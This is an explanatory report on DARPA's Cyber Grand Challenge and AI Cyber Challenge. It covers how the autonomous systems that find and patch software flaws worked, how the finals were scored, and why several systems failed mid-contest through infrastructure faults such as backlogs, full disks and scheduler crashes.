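# What DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge and AI Cyber Challenge show about the predictability of autonomous cyber systems

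## What were the two competitions, and what did the machines do without people?

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran the Cyber Grand Challenge and the AI Cyber Challenge, two competitions for computer systems that find and repair security flaws in software without human help. The Cyber Grand Challenge started in 2014 and ended in August 2016 with an all-day final in Las Vegas, where seven systems defended their own copies of a set of programs and attacked each other's. The AI Cyber Challenge ran from 2023 to 2025. Unlike the 2016 teams, its entrants could use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They worked on real open-source software, whose code anyone may read and change, and did not attack each other.

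Teams spent months or years building each system, but once a final began they could only watch. When a server ran out of memory or a patch broke the program it was supposed to protect, they could not restart the server or withdraw the patch. The record of the two finals therefore also shows how much the builders had foreseen.

### The basic terms

A *cyber reasoning system* is a program, in practice a large collection of programs, that finds, proves and repairs software flaws without human help. Each team entered one, and the organisers gave it *challenges*, which were programs or whole code bases in which they had usually planted flaws. When a system found a flaw, it could submit a *proof of vulnerability* (an input that demonstrates the flaw) and a *patch* (a change meant to remove it).

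The two contests differed in the proofs they required and the kind of code the systems patched. In 2016 a proof had to be an exploit, an input that turns the flaw to an attacker's advantage. The AI Cyber Challenge had a less demanding standard, and an input that crashed the program was usually enough. The 2016 systems patched the compiled program, the machine instructions that a processor runs. The 2024 and 2025 systems patched source code, the text that programmers write. Source code patches are far easier for a human reviewer to judge.

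*ATLANTIS* (2025), the paper on the system that won the AI Cyber Challenge, names fuzzing and symbolic execution as typical techniques of the earlier contest. *Fuzzing* means running a program on many generated inputs to find one that makes it misbehave. *Symbolic execution* means treating the program's inputs as unknowns and solving for values that lead to a chosen part of the code. If a program fails only when the first four bytes of its input form one particular number, purely random inputs would hit that number about once in four billion attempts. Symbolic execution reads the condition on those bytes from the program's instructions and solves for them directly. However, every branch in the code can double the number of cases to solve, so symbolic execution becomes very slow on large programs, while fuzzing keeps running.

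A code base with millions of lines has no single place to feed in such inputs, so testers use a *harness*, a small program that feeds test inputs to one part of the code. Under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), a flaw in the 2025 final scored only if some input could crash the program through a harness, so a serious weakness that no harness reached earned no points. The organisers supplied some of the flaws, but others were *zero-days*, real flaws that the software's maintainers did not yet know about.

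The predictability of such a system involves three separate questions. *Predictability of action* is whether the designers could say beforehand what the system would do, such as which program it would patch and when. *Predictability of effect* is whether they could say what would result, for example that a patched program would run too slowly to be useful. *Predictability of failure* is whether they could say how the system itself would go wrong, whether through a full disk or a bug in the code that submits patches. A system can be predictable in one of these ways but not another. A team that wrote the rule triggering every patch may know exactly what action the system will take but have no idea what the patch will do to a program the team has never seen.

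### The Cyber Grand Challenge

The 2016 final followed the format of "capture the flag" tournaments, in which security experts take programs apart, exploit the weaknesses they find and deploy repaired versions. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge* describes the final as the first such tournament played only by computers, with nearly $4 million in prizes. The competition began with 104 teams. According to the University of Virginia's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, 28 of them took part in the main qualifying event in June 2015 and seven reached the final.

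The finalists came from companies and universities. Mayhem came from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, Xandra from TECHx (the University of Virginia with the company GrammaTech), Mechanical Phish from Shellphish at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Rubeus from the defence contractor Raytheon. Lecture slides from ISSISP (2017), a summer school on computer security, attribute Galactica to the University of California, Berkeley, Jima to the University of Idaho and Crspy to the University of Georgia.

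DARPA tightly restricted what the programs could do by running them on DECREE, an operating system built for the contest. Programs request services from an operating system through system calls. Linux has hundreds of these, but DECREE had only seven, which let a program exit, send and receive data, wait for data, allocate and release memory, and get random numbers. A program could not open a file or start another program, so much of what an intruder does on a normal computer was impossible.

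In 2016, every exploit and patch passed through a central interface that the organisers controlled. To attack a rival, a system submitted an exploit to that interface in a fixed format. The organisers' equipment then ran it against the rival's copy of the program, so the systems did not break into each other's machines.

The final proceeded in rounds. In each round a system earned a score for each program in play:

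score = availability × security × evaluation

The *availability score* measured how well a patched program kept its functions and speed, from 0 if it did not work at all to 1 if it worked fully. The security score was 2 if no rival proved a vulnerability in the system's copy during that round, and 1 if any rival did. The evaluation score ran from 1.0 to 2.0 and rose with the number of rivals whose copies the system exploited. The three scores were multiplied, so a fully working program that nobody exploited earned 1 × 2 × 1.0 = 2 if its system attacked no one. The maximum was 4, which also required a successful exploit against every rival.

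Because the three numbers were multiplied together, a program that worked half the time received half the score it otherwise would have, no matter how secure it was or how well its owner attacked. By design, each patch also took the program down for one round, in which it scored nothing. A patch therefore helped only if it later gained more points than were lost in that round.

Sources disagree on whether the final had 95 or 96 rounds. In *the only winning move*, fuzyll examined the published score data and found 96 rounds, numbered 0 to 95. The lower figure most likely comes from mistaking the last round's number for the total. Most rounds had 15 programs in play and seven had between 10 and 14, so each system received 1,422 scores over the final.

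Mayhem won with 270,042 points, although it had stopped working properly midway through the contest. Communications of the ACM gives 262,036 for Xandra and 254,452 for Mechanical Phish; Rubeus, Galactica and Jima came next, and Crspy was last with 236,248. The top three won $2 million, $1 million and $750,000. DARPA (2016) audited the result before confirming it, and did not settle third place until 7 August. These totals are on a larger scale than the formula above, since 1,422 scores of at most 4 could total at most 5,688. If each score was multiplied by 100, Mayhem averaged 1.9 per program per round, close to the 2 that an untouched program earned when it worked and nobody exploited it.

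Communications of the ACM put the gap between first and last at under 11 percent, though by the final scores it was 12.5 percent of the total for Mayhem, the winner. This small gap doesn't show that the seven systems were nearly equal in skill, because a system drew points in every round just for having programs that ran. Mayhem next played against human teams in the capture-the-flag tournament at the DEF CON hacker conference and finished last of 15.

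### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA ran its second contest with the government's Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, and with support from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The fullest account of it is the retrospective study by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*. The researchers had the source code of all seven finalists and the organisers' database, and they talked to every finalist team. Some of them helped to build or run what they describe, so the study is not fully independent, but this also gave them access an outsider would not have had.

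The semifinal took place in August 2024 and cut 42 teams to seven. DARPA required finalists to have found flaws of more than one class. The systems worked on five well-known pieces of software: the Linux kernel, the web server Nginx, the database SQLite3, the build tool Jenkins and the document parser Apache Tika. The organisers had planted 59 flaws. DARPA (2024) reported that the systems together found 22 of them and patched 15 of those, and also found one real bug in SQLite3.

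In the semifinal, a system had to prove a flaw itself before it could score for a patch. Zhang and colleagues write that this rule held back systems that were better at repair than at discovery. In the final, a system could patch a flaw it had never triggered. The organisers also added three unscored exhibition rounds in April, May and June 2025 so teams could find faults in their systems before the scored round.

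That scored round lasted 142.7 hours, in seven phases. DARPA cut off each team's access to its own cloud account when the round opened and did not have to restore it until a week after the close. The systems could reach only the competition's own interface, the commercial language models the organisers had approved, and whatever they needed to build the challenge software. Each team's system had $85,000 to spend on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models, and any submission after the money ran out would not have counted. No system came near both limits. Team Atlanta, the heaviest spender, used $73,900 of its computing budget and $29,400 of its model budget.

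The organisers sent out 53 challenges and scored 48. The other five had no harnesses and were used only for research. The scored challenges came from 24 code bases, 14 written in C and 10 in Java, which ranged from 16,000 lines of code to the 4.9 million of Wireshark, a tool for inspecting network traffic. In 16 of the scored challenges, a flaw could be anywhere in the code, and the systems had 12 hours. The other 32 simulated a developer proposing a change. The systems received the code and the change, and had six hours to find a flaw that the change had introduced or exposed. Most of the planted flaws were handmade variations on old, known ones, because direct copies might have tested whether a language model remembered the answer.

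### What the 2025 systems did with a challenge

All seven systems ran many fuzzers in parallel. Six also had language models produce starting inputs for the fuzzers, mostly by writing short Python scripts that generated the data. Five also had models read the code and craft an input to trigger a flaw, with access to debuggers and other analysis tools. Even a failed attempt was useful, because a fuzzer could vary an input that had come close to triggering the flaw.

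Every system patched in a loop. A language model wrote a patch, in some systems after a separate step to diagnose the cause. The system then rebuilt the software and reran the proof of vulnerability to check whether the crash was gone. Six of the seven systems also ran the project's own tests. If anything failed, the system sent the error back to the model for another attempt. Once a patch passed, the system checked that it wasn't a duplicate and submitted it.

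Within that common pattern, the teams left very different amounts to the language models. Trail of Bits built its system, Buttercup, around fixed workflows and used models only where conventional tools fell short. Theori's RoboDuck gave the models as much freedom as possible. Team Atlanta's Atlantis ran eight different patching agents (language models that call tools in a loop) and stopped when any of them produced a valid patch. 42-b3yond-6ug's BugBuster found flaws mainly by ordinary fuzzing. FuzzingBrain's team had AI write more than 90 percent of the system's code. How much a team leaves to the models affects predictability of action, because a designer can read a fixed workflow beforehand but not a model's next decision.

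### How the 2025 final was scored

A system could earn points in four ways, and patches were worth the most:

| Submission | Points | What it had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | up to 2 | Crash the program reproducibly through a harness |
| Patch | up to 6 | Remove at least one flaw and pass the functional tests |
| Report check | up to 1 | Say correctly whether an automated warning described a real flaw |
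| Bundle | −7 to 7 | Link the proof, patch and warning that concern the same flaw |

The points for proofs, patches and report checks fell steadily with time, to half at the deadline. A patch worth 6 points at the start of the window was worth 4.5 halfway through. The organisers sent out 13 warnings for the report checks, eight true and five false. A bundle added half the value of the proof and patch inside it, plus up to 3 points for linking them to a warning. One wrong link made that whole amount negative, on the reasoning that a false link wastes more of a developer's time than a missing one.

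A patch counted as a repair only if it stopped every crash that any team's proofs, or the organisers' own, could cause through that flaw. This was a much stricter test than stopping the single proof a system might have had. But it was still automatic, and some patches pass such tests while leaving the real fault in place or changing the program's intended behaviour. These are called *semantically incorrect patches*.

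DARPA also tried to prevent some tricks beforehand. The guide forbade patches that hide a problem. For example, if a program released the same piece of memory twice, deleting every instruction that releases memory would stop the crash but would not be a valid repair. Teams faced disqualification for tampering with the competition's infrastructure, and the organisers wrote that they could not rule out loopholes in their scoring.

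To discourage guessing, they multiplied a system's points on each challenge by an *accuracy multiplier*:

multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

Here r is the share of the system's counted submissions on that challenge that were accurate. If half were accurate, the multiplier was 1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.9375, so a system with 20 points kept 18.75. At 90 percent accuracy, the system lost about 0.01 percent of its points. The penalty stayed small over most of the range, and a system lost half its points only when roughly 84 percent of its submissions were wrong.

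The score also depended on which submissions counted as wrong. A proof that did not reproduce lowered r, as did a patch that failed to build, fixed nothing or duplicated another patch. Resubmitting a valid proof left r unchanged but could still lose the team points, because only the last version scored and its value had fallen with time. A patch that built properly but failed the functional tests did not lower r, because human developers also submit patches, see the tests fail and try again.

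### The 2025 results

Team Atlanta won by a wide margin. The points below are from Zhang and colleagues and include the accuracy multiplier. The last column shows the share of accurate submissions over the whole round. It is from Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the slides DARPA's contest manager used to present the results.

| System (team) | Proofs | Patches | Report checks | Bundles | Total | Accurate |
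|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis (Team Atlanta) | 79.6 | 171.0 | 6.0 | 136.2 | 392.8 | 91% |
| Buttercup (Trail of Bits) | 52.4 | 100.9 | 1.0 | 65.1 | 219.4 | 89% |
| RoboDuck (Theori) | 54.3 | 101.6 | 4.9 | 49.8 | 210.7 | 44% |
| FuzzingBrain (All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain) | 52.3 | 68.8 | 6.2 | 26.4 | 153.7 | 54% |
| Artiphishell (Shellphish) | 47.8 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | 135.9 | 95% |
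| BugBuster (42-b3yond-6ug) | 70.1 | 14.2 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 105.0 | 89% |
| Lacrosse (Lacrosse) | 1.5 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 43% |

The top three teams received $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. The winner scored about 41 times as much as the last-place team, whereas the 2016 scores were within an eighth of each other. The gap was larger in 2025 partly because an idle system earned nothing. The ranking is still a poor guide to ability. BugBuster came second for proofs but sixth overall, and Zhang and colleagues warn that a low score may reflect an outage or a choice of strategy as easily as a lack of skill.

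Together the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. DARPA's own publications differ on how many flaws were planted. Carney's slides and a DARPA podcast give 70, which would mean that 77 percent were found and 61 percent patched. The organisers then reviewed their count and lowered it to 63. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) uses the corrected count, with 86 percent found and 68 percent patched, and Zhang and colleagues also count 63. The announcement loosely refers to "63 challenges" when it means 63 planted flaws. It also gives the share patched as 68 percent of the flaws "identified", but 43 is 68 percent of all 63 flaws and 80 percent of the 54 found.

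Some of the rise from 37 percent in the semifinal to 86 percent in the final was surely progress, as DARPA presents it, but the software, the rules and the language models had all changed between the two rounds. Many of the final's flaws were also not very hard to find. Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary parallel fuzzing on the same flaws under laboratory conditions, without a language model, and exposed 34 of the 63.

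The cost figures are also hard to reconcile. Carney reports that the seven systems spent $359,000 in total, or about $152 per successful task, and took an average of 45 minutes to produce a patch. But Zhang and colleagues list only about 590 counted submissions, including incorrect ones and excluding duplicates, which works out to about $600 each. The $152 figure may include the many duplicate proofs.

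DARPA announced 18 zero-days in August 2025, six in C code and 12 in Java, with patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues count 25 across 10 projects, with patches for 12, but do not say where the additional seven zero-days came from. Their count is the better one to use because it is later and uses the full competition database.

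## Why did Mayhem and other 2016 systems fail in the middle of the contest?

Mayhem won the 2016 final even though it sent no exploits or patches for much of the second half. No confirmed cause is public. Mechanical Phish, which came third, ran to the end despite at least five bugs, which its builders later described in detail. In both systems, the components that found flaws and wrote exploits and patches mostly worked. The trouble came from the databases, schedulers and submission code that fed data to those components and sent their results to the organisers.

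### How Mayhem worked

Mayhem began as a research tool at Carnegie Mellon University. Brumley (2018), who runs ForAllSecure, explains in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* how the company turned it into a contest system. The organisers supplied only compiled programs, so Mayhem first translated the machine instructions into a notation that analysis tools handle more easily. It then searched for flaws with several techniques at once.

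The team started with symbolic execution but found that combining techniques worked better than using any single one. Symbolic execution solved for an input that reached a promising part of the code, and a fuzzer then varied that input until the program crashed. Mayhem also searched around known crashes, because one bug often has another nearby. Brumley credits fuzzing with 67 percent of the bugs found and symbolic execution with 33 percent. Those shares count only the technique that made the final step, so they understate how much the fuzzer relied on symbolic execution.

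Mayhem defended programs with two kinds of patch. One hardened the whole program with general protections, whether or not Mayhem had found a flaw in it. The other added safety checks where a particular bug occurred. As soon as a program arrived, Mayhem began generating regression tests, which are inputs that show whether a changed program still behaves like the original. It replayed these tests on each patched version to measure how much functionality the program had lost and how much it had slowed down.

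A decision step then compared the candidates with the option of leaving the flawed original in place. A patch that slowed a program by 5 percent might not be worth deploying unless a rival seemed to be attacking. ForAllSecure's team captain, Alex Rebert, says one sign the team used was how quickly Mayhem found a bug. If it took two seconds or less, other systems would probably find the bug too, so a patch made sense.

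The team didn't know whether DARPA would send 10 programs, 100 or 1,000, so they also designed Mayhem to shift computing power towards the programs where it kept finding bugs.

For the first third of the final, all this worked well. Lunge Technology's *Scores as of this round*, part of the final's public archive, shows that by round 2 Mayhem was among the first three systems to prove a flaw in one of the programs. fuzyll calculated what a system that did nothing would have earned in each round, and Mayhem beat that figure in every round from 7 to 29. In its best round, round 22, it scored 3,219 points, while an idle system would have scored 2,400.

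### The breakdown

*Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*, a podcast that ForAllSecure produced, gives the fullest first-hand account. In it, Vamosi interviewed Rebert and two other builders, whom he introduces only as Tyler and Ned. During the final, DARPA gave the teams some data on the game, and the ForAllSecure team noticed a round in which Mayhem had sent no network traffic. They knew at once that something was wrong, because they had programmed Mayhem to send something every round, if only a fake exploit to distract the other systems. Mayhem sent nothing in the next two rounds either.

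Apart from this data, the team could see only the machine's power use and temperature, which both suggested that it was still under heavy load. They asked DARPA to restart it, expecting it to reconnect by itself, but DARPA refused. Mike Walker, who ran the contest for DARPA, said Mayhem "had simply stopped playing the game". He explained that the rules allowed recovery only after a failure of the hardware or of the contest's own framework, and that officials had paused the game for an audit and found neither.

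Accounts of when this happened differ. Dark Reading's *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest* places the crash more than halfway through the contest, while fuzyll says Mayhem did nothing for the last 30 or so rounds. The scores fuzyll published help narrow down the timing. From round 50 to round 70, Mayhem earned either exactly what an idle system would have earned or up to 22 points less. Losses that small would be expected if older patches were slowing their programs slightly. From round 71 to round 94, its score matched the idle figure exactly, presumably because the last programs it had patched had left the game and it had patched none of the new ones.

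The silence left Mayhem's copy of one of those new programs, NRFIN_00052, without a working repair for nineteen rounds. CodeJitsu, the team behind Galactica, exploited it in round 73, according to the results Schmidt lists, and Lunge Technology records another successful exploit against it in round 92.

Mayhem's builders at ForAllSecure have theories about the cause but have not confirmed any of them. Tyler suggests that a disk in the main database machine may have failed and slowed everything down. He also thinks he heard from officials that Mayhem was sending updates for rounds that had already ended. It might, for example, have submitted work for round 58 during round 60, and the organisers' interface would have rejected it. On this account, data arrived faster than Mayhem could store it, and the backlog kept growing. The analysis could then have continued at full power while every result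 came too late to count, which would explain why Mayhem was still using so much electricity when it appeared inactive.

The cause of the backlog is less clear. Ned believes that some fault slowed the system only after it had run for a certain time, and that the team had never played a game long enough to see it. The final lasted nine hours and 12 minutes by MIT Lincoln Laboratory's start and end times, whereas DARPA's practice sessions generally lasted about half an hour.

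The disk theory is hard to reconcile with Walker's audit, although a disk can slow down badly without failing. fuzyll reproduces hardware readings only for cooling power, water temperature and a water valve, none of which would reveal a slow disk. fuzyll also blames the breakdown on Mayhem taking too long to receive data, which is consistent with the backlog, but gives no source for this claim. Better evidence may not exist. Tyler says the team had little reason to record detailed logs, because the contest would happen only once and they could fix nothing afterwards.

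The most likely explanation is therefore that the machinery around Mayhem's analysis failed while the analysis itself kept running. Communications of the ACM refers to an "availability crisis", which is misleading if "availability" is meant as it was in the contest's scoring. Mayhem's copies of the programs ran almost perfectly throughout, but Mayhem's own activity had disappeared.

### The late recovery and the last flag

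Tyler remembers that Mayhem started working again near the end. He says it was still about ten rounds behind, but one program stayed in the contest long enough for a late submission to be valid. The scores partly support his account. In round 95, the last, Mayhem earned 1,800 points, 100 fewer than an idle system. Each patch took a program offline for one round, so patching one that rivals were already exploiting would have reduced Mayhem's score by exactly 100 points. If that is what happened, Mayhem's recovery left it with a slightly lower final score.

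The round of Mayhem's last successful attack is harder to establish. Each successful exploit against one rival in one round counted as a captured flag. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017) states that Mayhem submitted its last flag in round 49, but the paper's own table lists 185 flags for Mayhem in the first 49 rounds and 187 in the whole game. The number of programs Mayhem had exploited also rises from 10 to 11 between those two counts.

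The scores don't support a counting error as the explanation for the difference. Such an error would be possible because the rounds were numbered from 0, so the "first 49" end with round 48 and would leave out two flags captured in round 49. But each flag raised a working program's score for the round by a sixth, or 17 or 33 points, and Mayhem's total for round 49 was exactly 2,800. That is what 14 working programs earned when nobody exploited them and their owner attacked no one. The fifteenth program was probably NRFIN_00059, which Mayhem replaced with a patched version in that round, according to Lunge Technology.

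Mayhem's last visible action in round 49 was therefore to deploy a patch. Its score had not exceeded the idle figure since round 37. The two later flags left no clear trace in the scores either. From round 71 onwards, all of Mayhem's scores were multiples of 100, so none included an extra 17 or 33 points. Between rounds 50 and 70, a flag could have gone unnoticed only if a slow patch had cancelled out the gain. The archive's round summaries note only the first proof of a flaw in each program. According to fuzyll, DARPA's raw data record whether each exploit succeeded, so a count of Mayhem's successes by round could confirm or refute the claim about round 49. But fuzyll published only the scores, and Shellphish's table gives only totals, so the claim remains unconfirmed.

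Mayhem had already built its lead by the time it failed. fuzyll's figures add up to a lead over Xandra of 9,544 points after round 49 and 8,006 at the end. Mayhem lost so little of its lead because the 2016 scoring gave a system that did nothing almost as many points as one that kept playing.

### The bugs in Mechanical Phish

Shellphish had prepared Mechanical Phish carefully for hardware failures. The system ran on 64 machines, and if one failed, that machine's tasks could restart on another. The team kept five copies of the central database, each on its own machine, and a monitor could promote a spare if the main copy failed.

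None of the faults Team Shellphish later found in its system was a hardware failure. One was an assertion accidentally left in the PovFuzzer, a tool that turned crashes into exploits by changing the input one byte at a time. An assertion is a line of code that stops a task if some condition doesn't hold, and this one made the tool reject every challenge that consisted of several programs working together. According to the team, this left the system unable to exploit any of those challenges. Restarting the task on another machine would not have helped, because the same line would have stopped it again.

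A second bug limited Mechanical Phish to analysing network traffic from the first 15 rounds. A scheduled task was supposed to keep up with the recorded traffic, but every minute it tried to download all of it from the beginning, and the recording soon grew too large to download before the task timed out. This infrastructure fault also weakened the system's search for flaws, because recorded traffic included the organisers' functionality tests and rivals' exploits. These made good starting inputs for the fuzzer because they reached deep into a program or led directly to its flaw.

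Another fault was a race condition, a bug whose outcome depends on which of two processes acts first. One component of Mechanical Phish chose the patches and another submitted them. Sometimes one registered the end of a round before the other did, so the system submitted different patches for the same program in different rounds and lost a round of points each time. It made 107 submissions for the 78 challenges it patched, although some of the submissions were deliberate withdrawals.

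The most damaging faults were probably in scheduling. Mechanical Phish found crashes that it classed as exploitable in more than 40 programs but produced only 15 exploits. The assertion accounts for part of the gap. Shellphish attributed the rest to scheduling problems that they had still not identified when they wrote their account, five months after the final. They had found a related bug a few days before the contest. Kubernetes, the software that distributed work across the machines, could not start tasks as fast as the queue filled. They added workarounds but had no time to fix the cause, and some of their computing power went unused.

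Even so, Mechanical Phish captured 402 flags, more than any other system. Its analysis was evidently good, but the system failed to use much of what it found. Shellphish partly blame their own schedule. Members had spent an average of just under three months each on the project, and the team had put off integrating the components until the last minute.

Mechanical Phish's worst stretch after the opening rounds followed a patch it made to one program in round 39. For the next two rounds, the organisers' measurements showed a sharp drop in the performance of all the other programs it had patched. Its rule was to withdraw any patch that performed too badly, so it withdrew them all. Its score fell from 2,792 in round 39 to 1,048 in round 40, when an idle system would have earned 2,900. Shellphish attribute the measured drop in performance to interference between the organisers' measurements,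 which would mean that Mechanical Phish applied its rule correctly but to bad data.

### The other finalists

Rubeus, the Raytheon system, had an even worse round, scoring 744 points in round 27, when doing nothing would have earned 2,800. It stayed below 1,700 from round 26 to round 29. Its team told Shellphish that interference between measurements had affected Rubeus too, but this doesn't establish that interference caused the low scores. Shellphish also saw signs of overload in several systems during the final. Xandra, the runner-up, had no comparable drop in score and never fell below 2,300 points between rounds 3 and 93.

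### Trail of Bits in the 2015 qualifier

A strong system could also fail before the final. Trail of Bits, which came second in 2025, entered the 2015 qualifier. Each system had 24 hours to work on 131 programs, without attacking anyone. According to the company's *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015), its system identified vulnerabilities in 65 of the programs and rewrote 94. It finished ninth, two places short of the final. The company blames a "fatal flaw" that lowered its overall score.

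A general inability to find or patch flaws probably doesn't explain why Trail of Bits' system failed. The company's *Published Research* calls it the second-most effective entrant at both. However, a single weakness could greatly reduce a system's score in the qualifier. A program earned no points if its patch stopped none of the known attacks, however well the system had exploited it, and patches also lost points for damaging a program's function or speed. A fault that affected many patches at once could therefore have ruined an otherwise good result, but the two totals aren't enough to tell whether the decisive fault was of this kind or lay in the analysis or the machinery.

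### Mayhem against human teams

DARPA announced Mayhem as the first machine invited to compete in the DEF CON tournament. Mayhem came last with 72,047 points, only 1,321 behind the team in 14th place. The winners, the Plaid Parliament of Pwning (PPP) from Carnegie Mellon, scored 113,555. Brumley notes that Mayhem was ahead of some human teams for two of the three days.

Brumley knew the teams at the top and bottom of the table, because he was also PPP's faculty mentor. He mentions no outage in the match like the one in the final. He attributes the difference to the kinds of thinking that people and machines are good at. People can set details aside, sense which part of a program deserves attention and invent new kinds of attack, while Mayhem could look only for the classes of flaw that its builders had programmed it to find. One example he gives is the timing attack, in which an attacker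 learns a secret from how long a program takes to respond. A system not programmed to look for timing attacks would miss them however much computing power it had.

Mayhem did have advantages. At one point PPP suspected that a line of code was vulnerable but could not work out how to exploit it. Mayhem produced an exploit in a fraction of a second because it could track a combination of branches and program states too complicated for a person to follow.

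Brumley explains the loss to human teams only in general terms and doesn't trace particular lost points to particular limits. If he is right, Mayhem lost to them because of limits in its analysis. Its builders could have predicted that far more easily than that it would go silent in the final, because they knew which classes of flaw they had built it to find but had never seen it compete for nine hours.

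## Why did several AI Cyber Challenge systems stop working in the 2025 final?

Three of the seven systems stopped scoring long before the 2025 final ended. Three others kept running but lost points because of a bug in submission code, a wrong setting or a failure on a single project. As in 2016, most of the known causes were in the infrastructure supporting the analysis. Zhang and colleagues conclude that differences in stability explain most of the gap between the scores.

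The causes are hard to establish because each system ran many programs at once on many machines, and each team chose which of its logs to send to the organisers. The teams behind Lacrosse, BugBuster and Artiphishell later analysed their own failures, but there is only a hypothesis about why Buttercup and RoboDuck failed.

### The seven phases

*ATLANTIS* reports that a system could have up to eight challenges to work on at once. The final's seven phases were very unequal. The counts below come from the list of planted flaws in Zhang and colleagues' study.

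| Phase | Planted flaws | Software containing them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Commons Compress, Tika |
| 2 | 43 | PDFBox, POI, curl, systemd, shadowsocks-libev and seven others |
| 3 | 7 | Wireshark (6), dav1d (1) |
| 4 | 1 | FreeRDP |
| 5 | 0 | none |
| 6 | 1 | Log4j |
| 7 | 7 | Wireshark (6), XZ (1) |

Atlantis was active in all seven phases, while Lacrosse contributed only in the early ones. Buttercup and RoboDuck started well, but Buttercup's score stopped rising after phase three and RoboDuck's after phase four.

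According to this list, only nine planted flaws arrived after phase three. A flaw with no warning attached was worth at most 12 points: 2 for the proof, 6 for the patch and 4 for bundling them. Excluding zero-days, perfect and immediate answers to all nine would have earned 108 points, plus about 15 for the warnings issued in those phases. Buttercup finished 173 points behind Atlantis, so its breakdown can explain the whole gap only if it was already failing during phase three, when another seven flaws arrived.

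The study's lists of flaws, warnings and zero-days all put systemd and shadowsocks-libev, which had nine flaws between them, in phase two. One passage places both projects in the later phases, which would make the stop more damaging, but that passage is probably wrong.

The early stops also affect the cost figures. Trail of Bits (2025) reports that Buttercup spent $39,600, or $181 per point, and calls this "remarkable efficiency". The total was low partly because Buttercup had stopped working. Stopping early may also have lowered its cost per point, because the systems that kept running paid for phases four to six, which contained only two planted flaws. Only RoboDuck had a lower cost per point, at $151, and it had also stopped early.

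### Buttercup and RoboDuck

Zhang and colleagues think the same challenge, Wireshark, probably triggered both failures. Wireshark was the largest code base in the final and arrived in phase three. It compiles into 47 harnesses that take up a lot of disk space, so a system that didn't manage its disks carefully could run out of space and crash.

It is less clear how much space Wireshark needed. The current version of the study gives 20.9 GB per harness, or about 1 TB in total. An earlier version gave about 455 MB per harness, which is more plausible. Forty-seven harnesses of 455 MB come to 20.9 GB, so the current per-harness figure seems to be the total for all the harnesses.

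A single 21 GB build would not fill a large cloud disk, but these systems made many builds. Huang, Sheng and colleagues explain in *All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain* that their system compiled every harness three times, each time with a different *sanitiser*. A sanitiser is a set of checks, compiled into a program, that detects errors such as reading past the end of a block of memory. Every system also rebuilt the software to test each candidate patch. Nearly fifty builds of Wireshark would take up 1 TB, so the disk hypothesis could still be right at 21 GB per build if a system kept its old builds.

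During phase three, RoboDuck was still logging language-model activity on challenges from phase one, which suggests that it was not cleaning up after finished work. This might explain why it lasted a phase longer than Buttercup. The phases did not overlap, so the first Wireshark challenge had closed before phase four began. If a full disk stopped RoboDuck, leftover files had probably kept accumulating.

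One Python process handed out all the tasks in RoboDuck, Theori's system, according to *Two-year Recap* by lkmidas, BugBuster's main tester. A fault on the machine running that process could therefore have been enough to stop the whole system. lkmidas relied on an interview with Theori's team and warned that some details might be wrong.

The accounts Trail of Bits and Theori published within days of the announcement don't confirm the hypothesis. Trail of Bits' *Buckle Up, Buttercup* (2025) attributes the team's second place to accuracy and to scoring in every category. The only crash it describes happened in a practice round, when a filename that was too long stopped Buttercup after three of 18 challenges. Theori (2025) describes how RoboDuck finds, proves and patches flaws, but has no section on an outage.

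### Lacrosse, BugBuster and Artiphishell

The cause of Lacrosse's failure is better established. Zhang and colleagues report that, according to the team's post-mortem, the master scheduler, the machine that handed out the work, ran out of memory and crashed, and the system could not recover. One crash was enough to stop the whole system because, as lkmidas understood the design, the other machines communicated only with the scheduler.

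Lacrosse's only output after that was more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. Zhang and colleagues' account appears to place these duplicates after the crash, so they probably did not cause the memory shortage. The duplicates could reduce Lacrosse's score by no more than part of one proof's value. It lost far more by doing almost nothing for the rest of the contest.

BugBuster found flaws throughout the final but delivered very few patches. The organisers accepted 41 of its 45 counted proofs, nearly as many as the 43 they accepted from Atlantis. But BugBuster had only four counted patches, three of them valid, while Atlantis had 31 valid patches. As a result, BugBuster earned 70.1 points for proofs and 14.2 for patches. Its team attributes most of the missing patch points to a submission bug.

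The bug lost BugBuster many points. If BugBuster had repaired flaws at half Atlantis's rate, it would have produced about 15 valid patches instead of three. At the average of 4.7 points that those three earned, the additional patches would have added another 57 points and put it fourth instead of sixth, even without any extra bundles.

Zhang and colleagues don't describe the bug, but lkmidas, who wrote just before the results came out, describes changes that could easily have introduced one. When the organisers announced their final rules on duplicate patches, BugBuster's team added two components to avoid the penalty. The first tested each patch against the crashes from other flaws. If two patches each stopped the crash the other was written to fix, the system treated the two flaws as one, and the second component chose a single patch to submit.

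The team finished these components very close to the deadline, which lkmidas calls "a nightmare for testing". A fault in them could have held back good patches without affecting proofs, which fits BugBuster's scores. But lkmidas could not yet have known about the bug and doesn't mention one.

This happened to a team that had made stability its main aim. In the 2024 semifinal, build errors had stopped its system from doing anything on one or two challenges, so the team's mentor urged the team to use simple, proven techniques for the final. But the team usually restarted its tests when someone added a feature, so BugBuster rarely ran for long without interruption.

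Shellphish's post-mortem on Artiphishell reports several faults, including a wrong setting for the language-model budget. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether the limit was too high or too low, but Artiphishell spent only $2,900 of its $50,000, which suggests it was too low. lkmidas had understood from Shellphish's interview that the system's main technique used a huge amount of model budget, because an agent read the entire code base to work out what kinds of input the fuzzers should generate. Spending so little would be surprising if that agent had run as planned.

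### Obstacles in individual challenges

Even a working system could fail on a particular challenge. In Zhang and colleagues' laboratory tests, ordinary fuzzing exposed some flaws that the competing systems missed for reasons unrelated to how hard the flaws were to find.

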